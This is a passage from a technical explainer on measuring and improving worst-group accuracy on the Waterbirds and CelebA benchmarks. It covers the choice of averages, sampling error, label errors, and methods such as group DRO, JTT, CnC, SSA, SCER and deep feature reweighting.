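Its worst-group accuracy is 74%. Its raw test average, the share of all test images it gets right, is 88.5%. But half of the test images show birds on the wrong background, so this figure doesn't say how well the classifier would do on data like the training set. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report an adjusted average, which weights each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set:

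$$\text{adjusted average} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g^{\text{train}}}{n^{\text{train}}}\; \text{acc}_g$$

For this classifier, the sum is 0.730 × 99 + 0.038 × 80 + 0.012 × 74 + 0.220 × 96, or 97.3% with unrounded weights. The SpuCo package uses the same weighting for its own datasets, whose test sets contain the same number of examples from each group.

The adjusted average barely reflects accuracy on the smallest group. If accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 74% to zero, the adjusted average would drop by less than a point, to 96.5%. It is useful for checking whether a method that raises the worst group's score also lowers accuracy on the common groups.

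A third average weights all groups equally and is 87.3% here. Holstege and colleagues call this equal-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues call accuracy on group-balanced data "adjusted accuracy". This is easy to confuse with the adjusted average, which is ten points higher in this example. Anyone comparing "average accuracy" across papers has to check which weights each paper used. Otherwise, a reader who sees 88.5% in one paper and 97.3% in another could conclude that one method lowers average accuracy, even though the two classifiers are identical.

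Raw and adjusted average accuracy are nearly the same on CelebA because the training and test sets have similar group proportions. A hypothetical classifier with 96% accuracy on non-blond women, 99% on non-blond men, 85% on blond women and 45% on blond men would score 95.3% on both averages.

### How precise is a worst-group score?

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a slightly different score. If a classifier's accuracy on a group is p and the group has n test images, the standard error of the score is

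$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The CelebA test set has 180 images of blond men. An accuracy of 88% on this group has a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12 / 180) = 0.024, or 2.4 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval extends two standard errors in each direction, from about 83% to 93%. The other 19,782 test images don't narrow this interval because they belong to other groups.

| Smallest group | Images | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | Effect of one image (points) |
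|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land, test | 642 | 92% | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Waterbirds on land, validation | 133 | 92% | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Waterbirds on land, skewed validation set | 13 | 92% | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Blond men, test | 180 | 88% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Blond men, half of validation | 91 | 88% | 3.4 | 1.1 |

The validation rows matter because people use validation scores to choose settings. The version of Waterbirds that Holstege and colleagues used has only 13 validation images of waterbirds on land, so one image changes that group's accuracy by almost eight points, and the setting with the best worst-group accuracy will often have scored highest by chance.

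The formula probably understates the error on CelebA because it treats the images as independent, while CelebA has about 20 photographs per person on average. If a classifier misclassifies one photograph of a blond man, it will probably misclassify others of him too, so 180 photographs carry less information than they would if each showed a different man.

Two methods are usually tested on the same images, which makes the difference between their scores more precise than the separate standard errors suggest. The difference depends only on the images that one method gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose method A is right and B wrong on 12 of the 180 blond men, and B is right and A wrong on 4. A leads by 8 images, or 4.4 points, and the standard error of the difference is about √(12 + 4)/180, or 2.2 points, so the evidence for A is borderline. If A and B came from papers that report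 only their totals, one would have to treat the scores as independent. The standard error of the difference would then be about 3.4 points, and the same lead would be weak evidence.

Error bars in papers often show how much the score varies between training runs. Holstege and colleagues, for example, report 95% confidence intervals across runs, with ten runs for ResNet-50. Every run is scored on the same test images, so averaging more runs narrows the bars without reducing the sampling error of the test set.

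Taking the minimum over groups also biases the score downward, because it tends to select a group whose measured accuracy is below its true accuracy by chance. A classifier with a true accuracy of 92% on both waterbird groups, and higher on landbirds, would have a measured worst-group accuracy of about 91.4% on average. The bias is small here, but it grows when the groups are smaller or when more of them have similar accuracy.

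### Landbirds with the waterbird label

*MaskTune* (2022), which introduces a training method that hides the image regions a network relies on most, reports two defects in Waterbirds. Some of the Places scenes already contain birds, so an image labeled "landbird" can also show a waterbird. Some landbirds are mislabeled as waterbirds because their species names resemble those of waterbirds. The team removed the images with extra birds by hand and corrected the labels.

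A species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) suggests which birds these are. It labels the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as "water", although all three are songbirds that live on land, and it labels another towhee as "land". "Eastern" and "Western" both contain "tern", so a program that searched the species names for "tern" would have picked up all three. The table may not come from the Waterbirds files, but it fits *MaskTune*'s explanation well.

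If these are the mislabeled species, the error is large enough to affect scores. CUB has 200 species and the Waterbirds test set has 5,794 images, or about 29 per species. Three species would account for about 87 of the 1,284 test images labeled as waterbirds, and about 43 of the 642 "waterbirds on land" would be landbirds. A classifier that identified every bird correctly would be marked wrong on these images and score about 93% on that group. Networks can score higher because the training set has the same errors, so a network can learn to label meadowlarks as waterbirds. Among methods that score above 90%, a difference of a point or two may partly reflect how well each has learned the wrong labels.

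On the corrected dataset, *MaskTune* reports a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for standard training and contrasts it with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. It attributes the increase to the corrections, but the training settings may have differed too. Kirichenko and colleagues got 73.8% from standard training with 95% matching backgrounds, so the corrections may account for only about 7 of the 21 points. Measuring the effect of the corrections would require training the same network the same way on both versions of the dataset. Hill and colleagues mention the wrong labels but keep them because the uncorrected version is the standard one.

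### Who counts as blond?

No sharp boundary separates blond from light brown hair. *Can Vision-Language Models Replace Human Annotators* (2024) sorts the CelebA attributes into objective, semi-subjective and subjective ones, and classifies blond hair as semi-subjective and gender as objective.

Wu and colleagues measured how often two people disagreed when independently labeling 1,000 randomly chosen CelebA images, looking only at the cropped faces. They disagreed about blond hair on 101 images and about gender on 23. For comparison, they disagreed about eyeglasses on 3 images and about high cheekbones on 512, which is no better than guessing.

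The team then checked the dataset's own labels by finding 5,068 pairs of images that show the same photograph, sometimes edited differently. The two copies had conflicting labels for blond hair in 112 pairs and for gender in 12. Assigning "blond" at random with the same overall frequency would produce about 1,350 conflicting pairs, so the hair labels are far from random. Their 2% conflict rate is also much lower than the 10% disagreement between the two annotators. However, this comparison may make the labels look more reliable than they are, since two copies of a photograph can share the same mistake.

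Even a low rate of labeling errors can make a large share of a rare group wrong, because the errors come from much larger groups. CelebA's training set has 66,874 non-blond men and 1,387 blond men. If the labeling company had wrongly marked 1% of the non-blond men as blond, about 670 of the images labeled as blond men would be errors, nearly half the group.

Errors in the gender label have the same effect. Wu and colleagues checked 500 images labeled "male" and judged 21 of the labels (4.2%) to be wrong, compared with only one error among 563 images without that label. At that rate, about 2,900 of the 68,261 training images labeled "male" would be mislabeled. If the women in those images were blond as often as the other women in the dataset, around 700 of the 1,387 "blond men" would be women. That estimate extrapolates from 21 images and could easily be off by a factor of two, but it is a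 good reason to look at the images in this group before drawing conclusions.

These label errors make the score on blond men harder to interpret. If a man with brown hair is labeled "blond", a classifier that correctly predicts "not blond" loses a point, and the loss looks just like one caused by relying on gender. A blond woman labeled "male" can inflate the score, because a classifier that relies on gender will probably get her hair color right. The same errors affect the validation images that people use to fit or tune a new last layer. Wu and colleagues published corrected labels only for whether the mouth is slightly open, which does not help with this benchmark.

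### Different datasets under the same name

The *group DRO* code reads Waterbirds from a folder called "waterbird_complete95_forest2water2". The name appears to encode the 95% correlation and the two forest and two water categories. The WILDS software package also provides the dataset. A paper that says it used "Waterbirds" may have used different data.

Besides its skewed validation set, the Waterbirds version used by Holstege and colleagues has a slightly different training set, with 3,486 landbirds on land (12 fewer than in the standard release) and 1,069 waterbirds on water (12 more). Both versions have 4,615 landbirds and 1,379 waterbirds in training and validation combined, so Holstege and colleagues probably re-split the same birds with the same labels. A skewed validation set makes the benchmark more realistic, but DFR scores from this version are not comparable with those from the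 standard release.

Kirichenko and colleagues showed experimentally that changing the correlation can move the worst-group accuracy of standard training by more than 50 points. *MaskTune*'s corrected release changes the labels and leaves out some images, so its scores also belong in a separate comparison.

The CelebA task can vary between papers, because any of the 40 attributes can serve as the label and any other as the spurious feature. In *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) use smiling as the label and blond hair as the spurious feature, and say that they follow the group DRO literature. But Sagawa and colleagues used blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious feature, which is the usual task. With a small network trained from scratch, Truong and Truong report worst-group accuracies between 87.0% and 89.1%, at most about three points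 below their average accuracies. Sagawa and colleagues found a gap of more than 50 points with standard training on the usual task. The smiling task seems to have almost no gap to close, so the high worst-group scores are weak evidence of robustness on the usual task.

The counts for every group in every split show whether the split, correlation or task has changed, but they may not show label corrections that moved only a few images between groups. For Waterbirds, one therefore also needs to know which release the labels came from.

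## Training the whole network for its worst group

Standard training minimizes an average loss in which waterbirds on land, at 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images, hardly count. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of the worst group instead. Sagawa and colleagues define the trained network by

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \,\in\, g} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

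where n_g is the number of training examples in group g. No weighted average of the group losses can exceed the largest of them, so a network with a low worst-group loss also has a low average loss, whatever the mix of groups in new data. This kind of training requires a group label for every training example. The finished network doesn't need group labels to classify new images.

### One update with four groups

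Training could simply work on whichever group is worst at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable. Their own algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, equal for all groups at the start, and alternates between two steps. It first raises the weights of groups with a high loss:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Here L_g is the group's current loss, η is a step size, and the denominator makes the weights sum to 1. The method then adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the weighted loss, which is the sum of q_g L_g over the groups.

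Suppose that η is 0.1, every weight starts at 0.25, and the four groups have the losses in this table.

| Group | Loss | Growth factor | Weight after 1 update | Weight after 20 updates at these losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 0.05 | 1.005 | 0.237 | 0.043 |
| Landbirds on water | 0.60 | 1.062 | 0.250 | 0.128 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.50 | 1.162 | 0.273 | 0.772 |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.20 | 1.020 | 0.240 | 0.057 |

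A single update hardly changes the group weights, but the growth compounds, and after 20 updates waterbirds on land would have 77% of the weight. In real training, the loss on this group falls as its weight grows, and the weight then shifts toward whichever group has become the worst. Sagawa and colleagues prove that if the loss is convex, the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group loss at a rate of 1/√T after T updates. A deep network's loss isn't convex, so the proof doesn't cover it.

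### Why it fails when the network fits every training image

If a network's loss is almost zero on every training image, its worst-group loss is almost zero too. The growth factors are then all close to 1, so the group weights barely change. The objective is therefore almost equally low for a network that recognizes birds and one that relies on the background and has memorized the exceptions.

Sagawa and colleagues showed this by training ResNet-50 with both objectives under three settings of regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. In the ordinary setting, they applied a small penalty on squared weights and trained until the network had fitted the data. In the second, they multiplied the penalty by 10,000 on Waterbirds and by 1,000 on CelebA. In the third, they kept the small penalty but stopped after one epoch (one pass through the training data),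 instead of 300 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset and regularization | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
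| CelebA, ordinary | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, early stopping | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

Regularization alone made standard training much worse for the rare groups. When a network can't fit every example, its average loss is lowest if the ones it gets wrong come from a small group. Group DRO rules out that solution but lowers average accuracy. With early stopping, its average accuracy was 93.2% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA, compared with 97.3% and 94.8% for ordinary standard training.

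Under ordinary regularization, group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but it raised it by almost 17 points on Waterbirds, even though the networks trained with and without it had both fitted every training image. The Waterbirds result contradicts Sagawa and colleagues' statement that group DRO brought no improvement in this setting. Perhaps the changing group weights led the network to learn more about the birds before it had memorized the exceptions. Last-layer retraining can test whether group DRO produces better features or only a better last layer.

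### Allowing for the size of a group

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on the test set than in training. For the largest group the drop was 1.0 point. Equal training losses therefore lead to unequal test losses, and Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding a term to each group's loss before taking the maximum:

$$\max_{g}\; \left( L_g + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right)$$

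The constant C is tuned, and C = 2 did best on the Waterbirds validation set. At that value, the added term is 2/√56 = 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 2/√3498 = 0.03 for landbirds on land, so waterbirds on land count as the worse group until their training loss is 0.23 below that of landbirds on land. Worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the smallest group has 1,387 images, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. A larger C isn't always better, since training on Waterbirds with C = 4 favored the small groups at the expense of the large ones.

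After a wider search over penalties, stopping times and C, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. Later papers used these results as the target for methods that train without group labels.

Group DRO can help even when the group labels are imperfect. In another CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender labels with the attribute "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for standard training. But someone still has to suspect that gender matters before they can pick an attribute related to it.

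### Giving every group the same weight

Group DRO adjusts its weights throughout training. A simpler method fixes them in advance so that every group counts equally. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights always gives the group DRO solution, though finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. For other losses, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which a compromise keeps both losses at or below 0.6, while minimizing the loss under any fixed weights leaves one example with a loss of 1.0. In their experiments, equal group weights reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, a few points below group DRO.

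There are two ways to equalize the groups. Subsampling, which Sagawa and colleagues used in their study of model size, randomly cuts every group to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds that leaves four groups of 56 images, or 224 in total. Reweighting keeps all the images but draws those from small groups more often. To balance the Waterbirds groups, training must draw each waterbird on land about 62 times as often as each landbird on land.

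In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues compared group subsampling and group reweighting with group DRO. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. Subsampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% on Waterbirds and 85.6% on CelebA, compared with 87.6% and 84.3% for reweighting and 87.1% and 86.9% for group DRO. These differences were not statistically significant. Subsampling took a median of 5 minutes per epoch across the study's four datasets, while group DRO took 39.

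Reweighting, like group DRO, depends on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only a weak penalty and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy averaged over the four datasets fell by 12 points for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but only 1.5 for subsampling. They point out that reweighting with early stopping amounts to a kind of subsampling. Their best reweighted Waterbirds network stopped after three epochs. If an epoch has as many draws as there are training images, each waterbird on land had been drawn about 64 times by then, while more than a third of the landbirds on land had never been drawn.

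Subsampling performs poorly when the discarded data contain information the network needs. On the text dataset MultiNLI, it reached 68.9% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 78.0% for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words, the spurious feature in MultiNLI, are too weak a cue to justify discarding so much data.

All these methods need group labels for the whole training set. Balancing only the two classes doesn't require them, and reweighting the classes gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 82.9% on CelebA. Subsampling the classes did worse, at 82.4% and 79.9%. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that subsampling may discard the few examples of the worst group, but this can't explain the result if that group is waterbirds on land or blond men, because both belong to the rarer class and subsampling keeps every image in that class. It does reduce the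 number of images of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56.

On CelebA, balancing the labels removes the network's bias toward "non-blond" but makes gender a more useful cue. Once half the images show blond people, a rule that calls every woman blond and every man non-blond is right about 71% of the time, up from 55%.

The most surprising result is that standard training, without any balancing, reached 85.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% for Sagawa and colleagues. The gain is probably in large part because Idrissi and colleagues searched more settings and chose among them by worst-group validation accuracy. When they chose by average validation accuracy, worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 15.6 points for standard training, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for group subsampling. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for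 training it.

### Training twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a first network's mistakes in place of group labels. The method, JTT, trains a network in the standard way for a limited number of epochs and records which training images the network misclassifies. It then trains a second network on the same training set, with the misclassified images repeated many times. If the first network relies on the background, its mistakes will mostly be waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

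This only partly happens on Waterbirds. The published rates imply an error set of about 256 images, divided roughly as shown in this table. The last column shows the second network's training data if each error appears 50 times, a factor chosen for illustration.

| Group | Training images | In the error set | With errors repeated 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,694 |
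| Landbirds on water | 184 | 69 | 3,565 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 2,457 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 7,721 |

The first network misclassifies 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but more than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, whose background matches their label. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how rare the waterbird label is. Repeating the error set lowers the share of birds on matching backgrounds from 95% to about 65% and raises the share of waterbirds from 23% to 58%, so JTT weakens the correlation and also changes the balance of labels.

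Both changes seem to matter. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set. When they instead replaced each image in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy hardly changed, at 86.0%. The gain therefore comes from how many images of each group the error set contains, and the particular images make little difference.

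JTT needs no group labels for the training images, but it needs them for the validation images because it is sensitive to its settings. If the first network trains too long, it memorizes the exceptions and makes few mistakes, and if it stops too soon, its mistakes have little to do with the groups. On Waterbirds, final worst-group accuracy was high when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs and lower outside that range. Choosing the settings by average validation accuracy cut worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA.

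JTT may need only a small validation set. On Waterbirds, it still reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy with a tenth of the validation images (119), but this fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, it reached 82.2% with a twentieth (993 images).

JTT's first network may not be necessary. In experiments by Idrissi and colleagues, JTT scored 85.6% on Waterbirds and 75.6% on CelebA. This was no better than reweighting the two labels, which requires only one round of training and has fewer settings to tune.

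### Pulling the groups together

Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, also begin with a standard network, but use its predictions to change the features of a second one. Their method, CnC, treats a prediction of "waterbird" as a sign that the background is water. For each training image, called the anchor, it selects two kinds of comparison images:

- Positives have the same label as the anchor but a different prediction. For a waterbird on water, they are mostly waterbirds on land.
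- Negatives have a different label but the same prediction. For a waterbird on water, they are mostly landbirds on water.

Training then makes the anchor's features more similar to those of the positives and less similar to those of the negatives. If z is the anchor's feature vector, scaled to length 1, and z⁺ and z⁻ are those of the comparison images, the contrastive loss for one positive is

$$-\log \frac{e^{z \cdot z^{+}/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{z \cdot z^{+}_m/\tau} + \sum_n e^{z \cdot z^{-}_n/\tau}}$$

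where τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. With one positive, one negative and τ = 0.5, the loss is 1.46 if the similarity is 0.2 to the positive and 0.8 to the negative. Exchanging the two similarities lowers it to 0.26. CnC minimizes a weighted sum of this loss and the ordinary classification loss.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, within one label, the gap between worst-group and average loss is at most a constant times the average distance between the groups' features, plus a term that shrinks as the groups grow. The theorem limits only this gap, so a network that gave all waterbirds identical features could still misclassify every one of them. CnC keeps the classification loss for this reason.

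CnC reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA, close to the 89.9% and 88.9% that Zhang and colleagues obtained with group DRO. Its average accuracy was about five to six points lower than with standard training. Most of the improvement in worst-group accuracy comes from how CnC selects comparison images. When the team chose them by label alone, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.3%, about the same as with standard training. Most positives then have the same background as the anchor, so the network can satisfy the contrastive loss by relying on the background.

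The training step uses no group labels, but choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would again require them in the validation set. CnC works poorly when the first network's predictions don't track the spurious feature well. On colored digits, its worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% with the true color labels to 53.2% when each label had a 25% chance of being replaced with a random one. JTT fell further, from 78.4% to 43.6%.

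On the real datasets, the first network's predictions matched the spurious feature for 94.7% of Waterbirds images and 84.0% of CelebA images. The Waterbirds figure is weak evidence that the network relied on the background, because the bird's label matches its background in 95% of the training images. A network that had memorized every label would score just as well and give CnC no positives. The match rate on the 240 birds with the wrong background would be more informative. On CelebA, the label matches gender only 55% of the time, so the 84% match rate shows that the predictions carry information about gender.

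### Spreading group labels from a small set

JTT and CnC infer the groups from a model's mistakes and use any available group labels only to choose settings. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (SSA; Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also uses those labels for training. SSA trains one network to recognize the spurious feature, such as the background, and uses it to label the remaining images. It then runs group DRO with the predicted groups.

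The background network learns from images with known backgrounds and from pseudo-labels, which are its own confident guesses about other images. SSA splits the unlabeled images into parts and repeats the procedure so that the network never labels images it has trained on. Nam and colleagues found that this worked better than training on all the unlabeled images.

Training on all confident guesses would bias the pseudo-labels toward the majority, because the network sees more examples of the large groups, becomes confident about them sooner, and would then train on still more of them. SSA counters this with a separate confidence threshold for each group. If the smallest group has 20 labeled images and 30 confident guesses, each other group can contribute at most 50 images, counting both labeled images and guesses, so a group with 40 labeled images can add only its 10 most confident guesses.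 The thresholds apply only while the background network is training. Afterward, every image receives a predicted group.

In the main experiments, SSA uses the validation set both as its labeled images and to tune group DRO. Nam and colleagues report worst-group accuracy similar to that of group DRO with full labels, even when only 993 of 182,637 CelebA images are labeled. The usual Waterbirds validation set helps SSA because its backgrounds are balanced, so a background network trained on it can't score well by recognizing birds. A validation set as skewed as the training data would offer less protection against this shortcut.

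Errors in the predicted groups can also do harm. If the background network mistook 2% of the 1,057 waterbirds on water for waterbirds on land, it would add 21 misclassified images to a group of 56. Group DRO would then average the loss on the difficult images with the loss on much easier ones, and the network would appear to perform better on the group than it does.

### Penalizing the spurious direction

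Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, extend group DRO with a penalty on the features. Their method, SCER, computes the mean feature vector of each group during training. To get a spurious direction, it takes the difference between the means for waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and averages it with the corresponding difference for landbirds. The difference between the means for the two kinds of bird on the same background gives a core direction. SCER penalizes last-layer weights that point along the spurious direction and rewards weights that point along the core direction. Because the penalty also depends on how far apart the group means are, it changes the feature extractor as well as the last layer.

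The idea comes from a formula for the worst-group error in a simplified setting, where each group's features follow a bell curve of the same shape and the minority groups are almost absent from training. For a classifier that relies on the spurious feature, the formula is

$$\text{worst-group error} = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}s - \tfrac{1}{2}c\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and s and c measure how strongly the classifier's scores respond to the spurious and core directions. If s is 1 and c is 2, the error is Φ(−0.5), or 31%. Reducing s to zero lowers it to 16%.

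Unlike this formula, the penalty used in training takes the absolute value of each difference in means and averages the weight vectors of all the labels. In a two-label classifier, the two weight vectors can be exact opposites, which would make that average zero. The formula therefore motivates the penalty but doesn't guarantee that it works.

Park and colleagues report worst-group accuracies for SCER of 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, compared with 78.6% and 89.0% for group DRO. They took the group DRO scores from an earlier benchmark. Against a better-tuned group DRO with early stopping, SCER led by 1.0 point on Waterbirds (91.7% to 90.7%) and 1.3 points on CelebA (91.9% to 90.6%). The 1.3-point lead on CelebA amounts to about two of the 180 blond men in the test set.

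Their own ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, show similarly modest effects. On colored digits with a 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% without the penalty, 71.6% with either half of it and 72.8% with both. On CelebA, either half alone gave about 91%, and combinations of penalty strengths ranged from 90.7% to 91.4%, a difference of about one image in the group of blond men.

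The gains were much larger in extreme cases. With a 99% correlation between color and digit, SCER reached 56.0% and group DRO 38.7%. With one group missing from training altogether, the scores were 59.6% and 44.1%. SCER can still estimate a spurious direction from the label that appears in both colors, while group DRO has no images from the missing group to weight. Both methods need group labels for the full training and validation sets.

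ElRep, another 2025 method in the comparison, penalizes the overall size of the features without singling out a spurious direction. It matched SCER's 91.4% on CelebA. On MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with indoor and outdoor backgrounds, it scored 72.1%, about ten points below standard training.

Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, try to apply the worst-case idea without group labels. Where no natural grouping is available, they draw random subsamples of the training data and treat each as if it came from a different source. They then prepare for the worst mixture of these sources, using unlabeled images from the setting where the classifier will operate. They hope that some subsamples will resemble a single group, which is unlikely on Waterbirds unless the subsamples are very small. A random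 subsample of 100 images contains about five birds on the wrong background and almost never more than 15. Their method also keeps the feature extractor from standard training unchanged and fits only linear classifiers to its features.

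## Retraining the last layer on balanced held-out data

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image, and tuning it takes many full training runs. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced by Kirichenko and colleagues, takes a network trained the standard way and retrains only its last layer, using group labels only for a held-out set. On Waterbirds, DFR needs labels for 1,199 validation images, while group DRO also needs them for the 4,795 training images.

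### The procedure

1. Train the network on the full training set with ERM, without group labels or early stopping. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, for 100 epochs on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA.
2. Discard the last layer. Run every validation and test image through the remaining layers once and save the 2,048 features of each.
3. Standardize each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the held-out data. Apply the same numbers to the test features.
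4. Draw a group-balanced subset of the validation set. Keep every image of the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group.
5. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to this subset.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 on ten random subsets and average the ten sets of weights.
7. Measure the accuracy of the averaged classifier on each group of the test set.

With labels y of +1 and −1, step 5 finds the weights w and constant b that minimize

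$$\sum_j |w_j| + C \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot x_i + b)}\right)$$

The first sum is the L1 penalty and the second is the loss. C multiplies the loss, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. C is the only setting that DFR tunes.

A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum, so averaging the weights of ten classifiers gives the same result as averaging their scores. The network then needs only a single last layer. The two averages match only if all ten fits use the same standardization. A public script for DFR, *dfr_evaluate_spurious.py*, therefore computes the means and standard deviations once, on the whole validation set, before the final fits.

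Two of the script's defaults can mislead someone comparing its results with the paper's. The script averages 20 fits instead of ten, and its "mean accuracy" for DFR is the raw test average, while Kirichenko and colleagues report the adjusted average.

### What the repair gains and costs

Kirichenko and colleagues ran the procedure on both image datasets and on two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. CivilComments is a collection of online comments labeled toxic or not, in which mentions of groups such as women or Muslims are the spurious feature.

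| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Adjusted average, ERM | Adjusted average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

A second study by largely the same team replicated the image results. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) trained new networks with somewhat different settings, and DFR raised the networks' worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 91.1% on Waterbirds and from 44.0% to 89.4% on CelebA.

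On CelebA, DFR raises worst-group accuracy enough to label about 75 more of the 180 blond men in the test set correctly, but it also lowers average accuracy by four points, which means roughly 800 more errors among all 19,962 test images. One of the paper's appendix tables gives the average after DFR as 89.6% instead of 91.3%, which would make the drop larger. Whether this is a good trade depends on how much an error on each group matters.

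Part of the drop in accuracy is unavoidable, because the new layer relies less on gender and background, which help classify the majority groups. Balancing also changes the label proportions. CelebA's training set has 5.7 non-blond people for every blond one, while the balanced subset has equal numbers of each. For a well-calibrated classifier, this change alone multiplies the odds of "blond" by 5.7, so a face that had a 15% probability of being blond now has about 50%. Some of the gain for blond men, and some of the new errors on everyone else, would occur even if the layer relied on gender as much as before.

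DFR's scores are close to the published group DRO results, 1.5 points higher on Waterbirds and 0.6 points lower on CelebA. The smallest Waterbirds groups have 642 test images each, which gives a 92.9% score a standard error of 1.0 point, so neither difference shows that one method is better. SSA, which uses the same group labels as DFR, scored 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA.

DFR and group DRO clearly differ in how much computation they need. Once the features are on disk, DFR needs seven small fits to choose the penalty and ten for the final classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a last layer on 1.2 million images in minutes on one GPU, not counting the single pass that extracts the features. The comparison with group DRO leaves out the computation needed to train the base network, which is fair if that network already exists.

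### Fitting 2,048 weights to 532 images

A balanced subset of the standard Waterbirds validation set has 532 images, 133 from each group. On CelebA, the 182 blond men allow 728.

Either subset has far fewer images than the 2,048 weights in the new layer, so a linear classifier can almost always fit it perfectly, even with random labels. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that the layer relies on features of the bird.

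The L1 penalty helps by setting many weights to exactly zero. A feature j keeps a weight of zero as long as

$$C\,\Big|\sum_i (1-p_i)\, y_i\, x_{ij}\Big| \le 1$$

where p_i is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of image i. The sum measures how much the feature would help with what the classifier still gets wrong. A penalty on squared weights has no such threshold and gives nearly every feature at least a small weight.

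At the start of a fit, all weights are zero and every p_i is 0.5. For a standardized feature whose correlation with the label is r, the left side is then C × 532 × 0.5 × |r|, so the feature can receive weight only if |r| exceeds 1/(266C). In a sample of 532 images, even a feature unrelated to the label will typically show a correlation of about 0.04.

| C | Correlation needed | Unrelated features that pass by chance |
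|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.038 | 39% |
| 0.03 | 0.125 | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.376 | practically none |

These percentages describe only the first step. As useful features gain weight, the p_i rise and the sum generally shrinks, which makes it harder for other features to enter. The choice of C still matters, as the table shows. At C = 0.03, about eight of 2,048 unrelated features would pass, while at C = 0.01 the penalty also excludes features that carry a moderate amount of real information.

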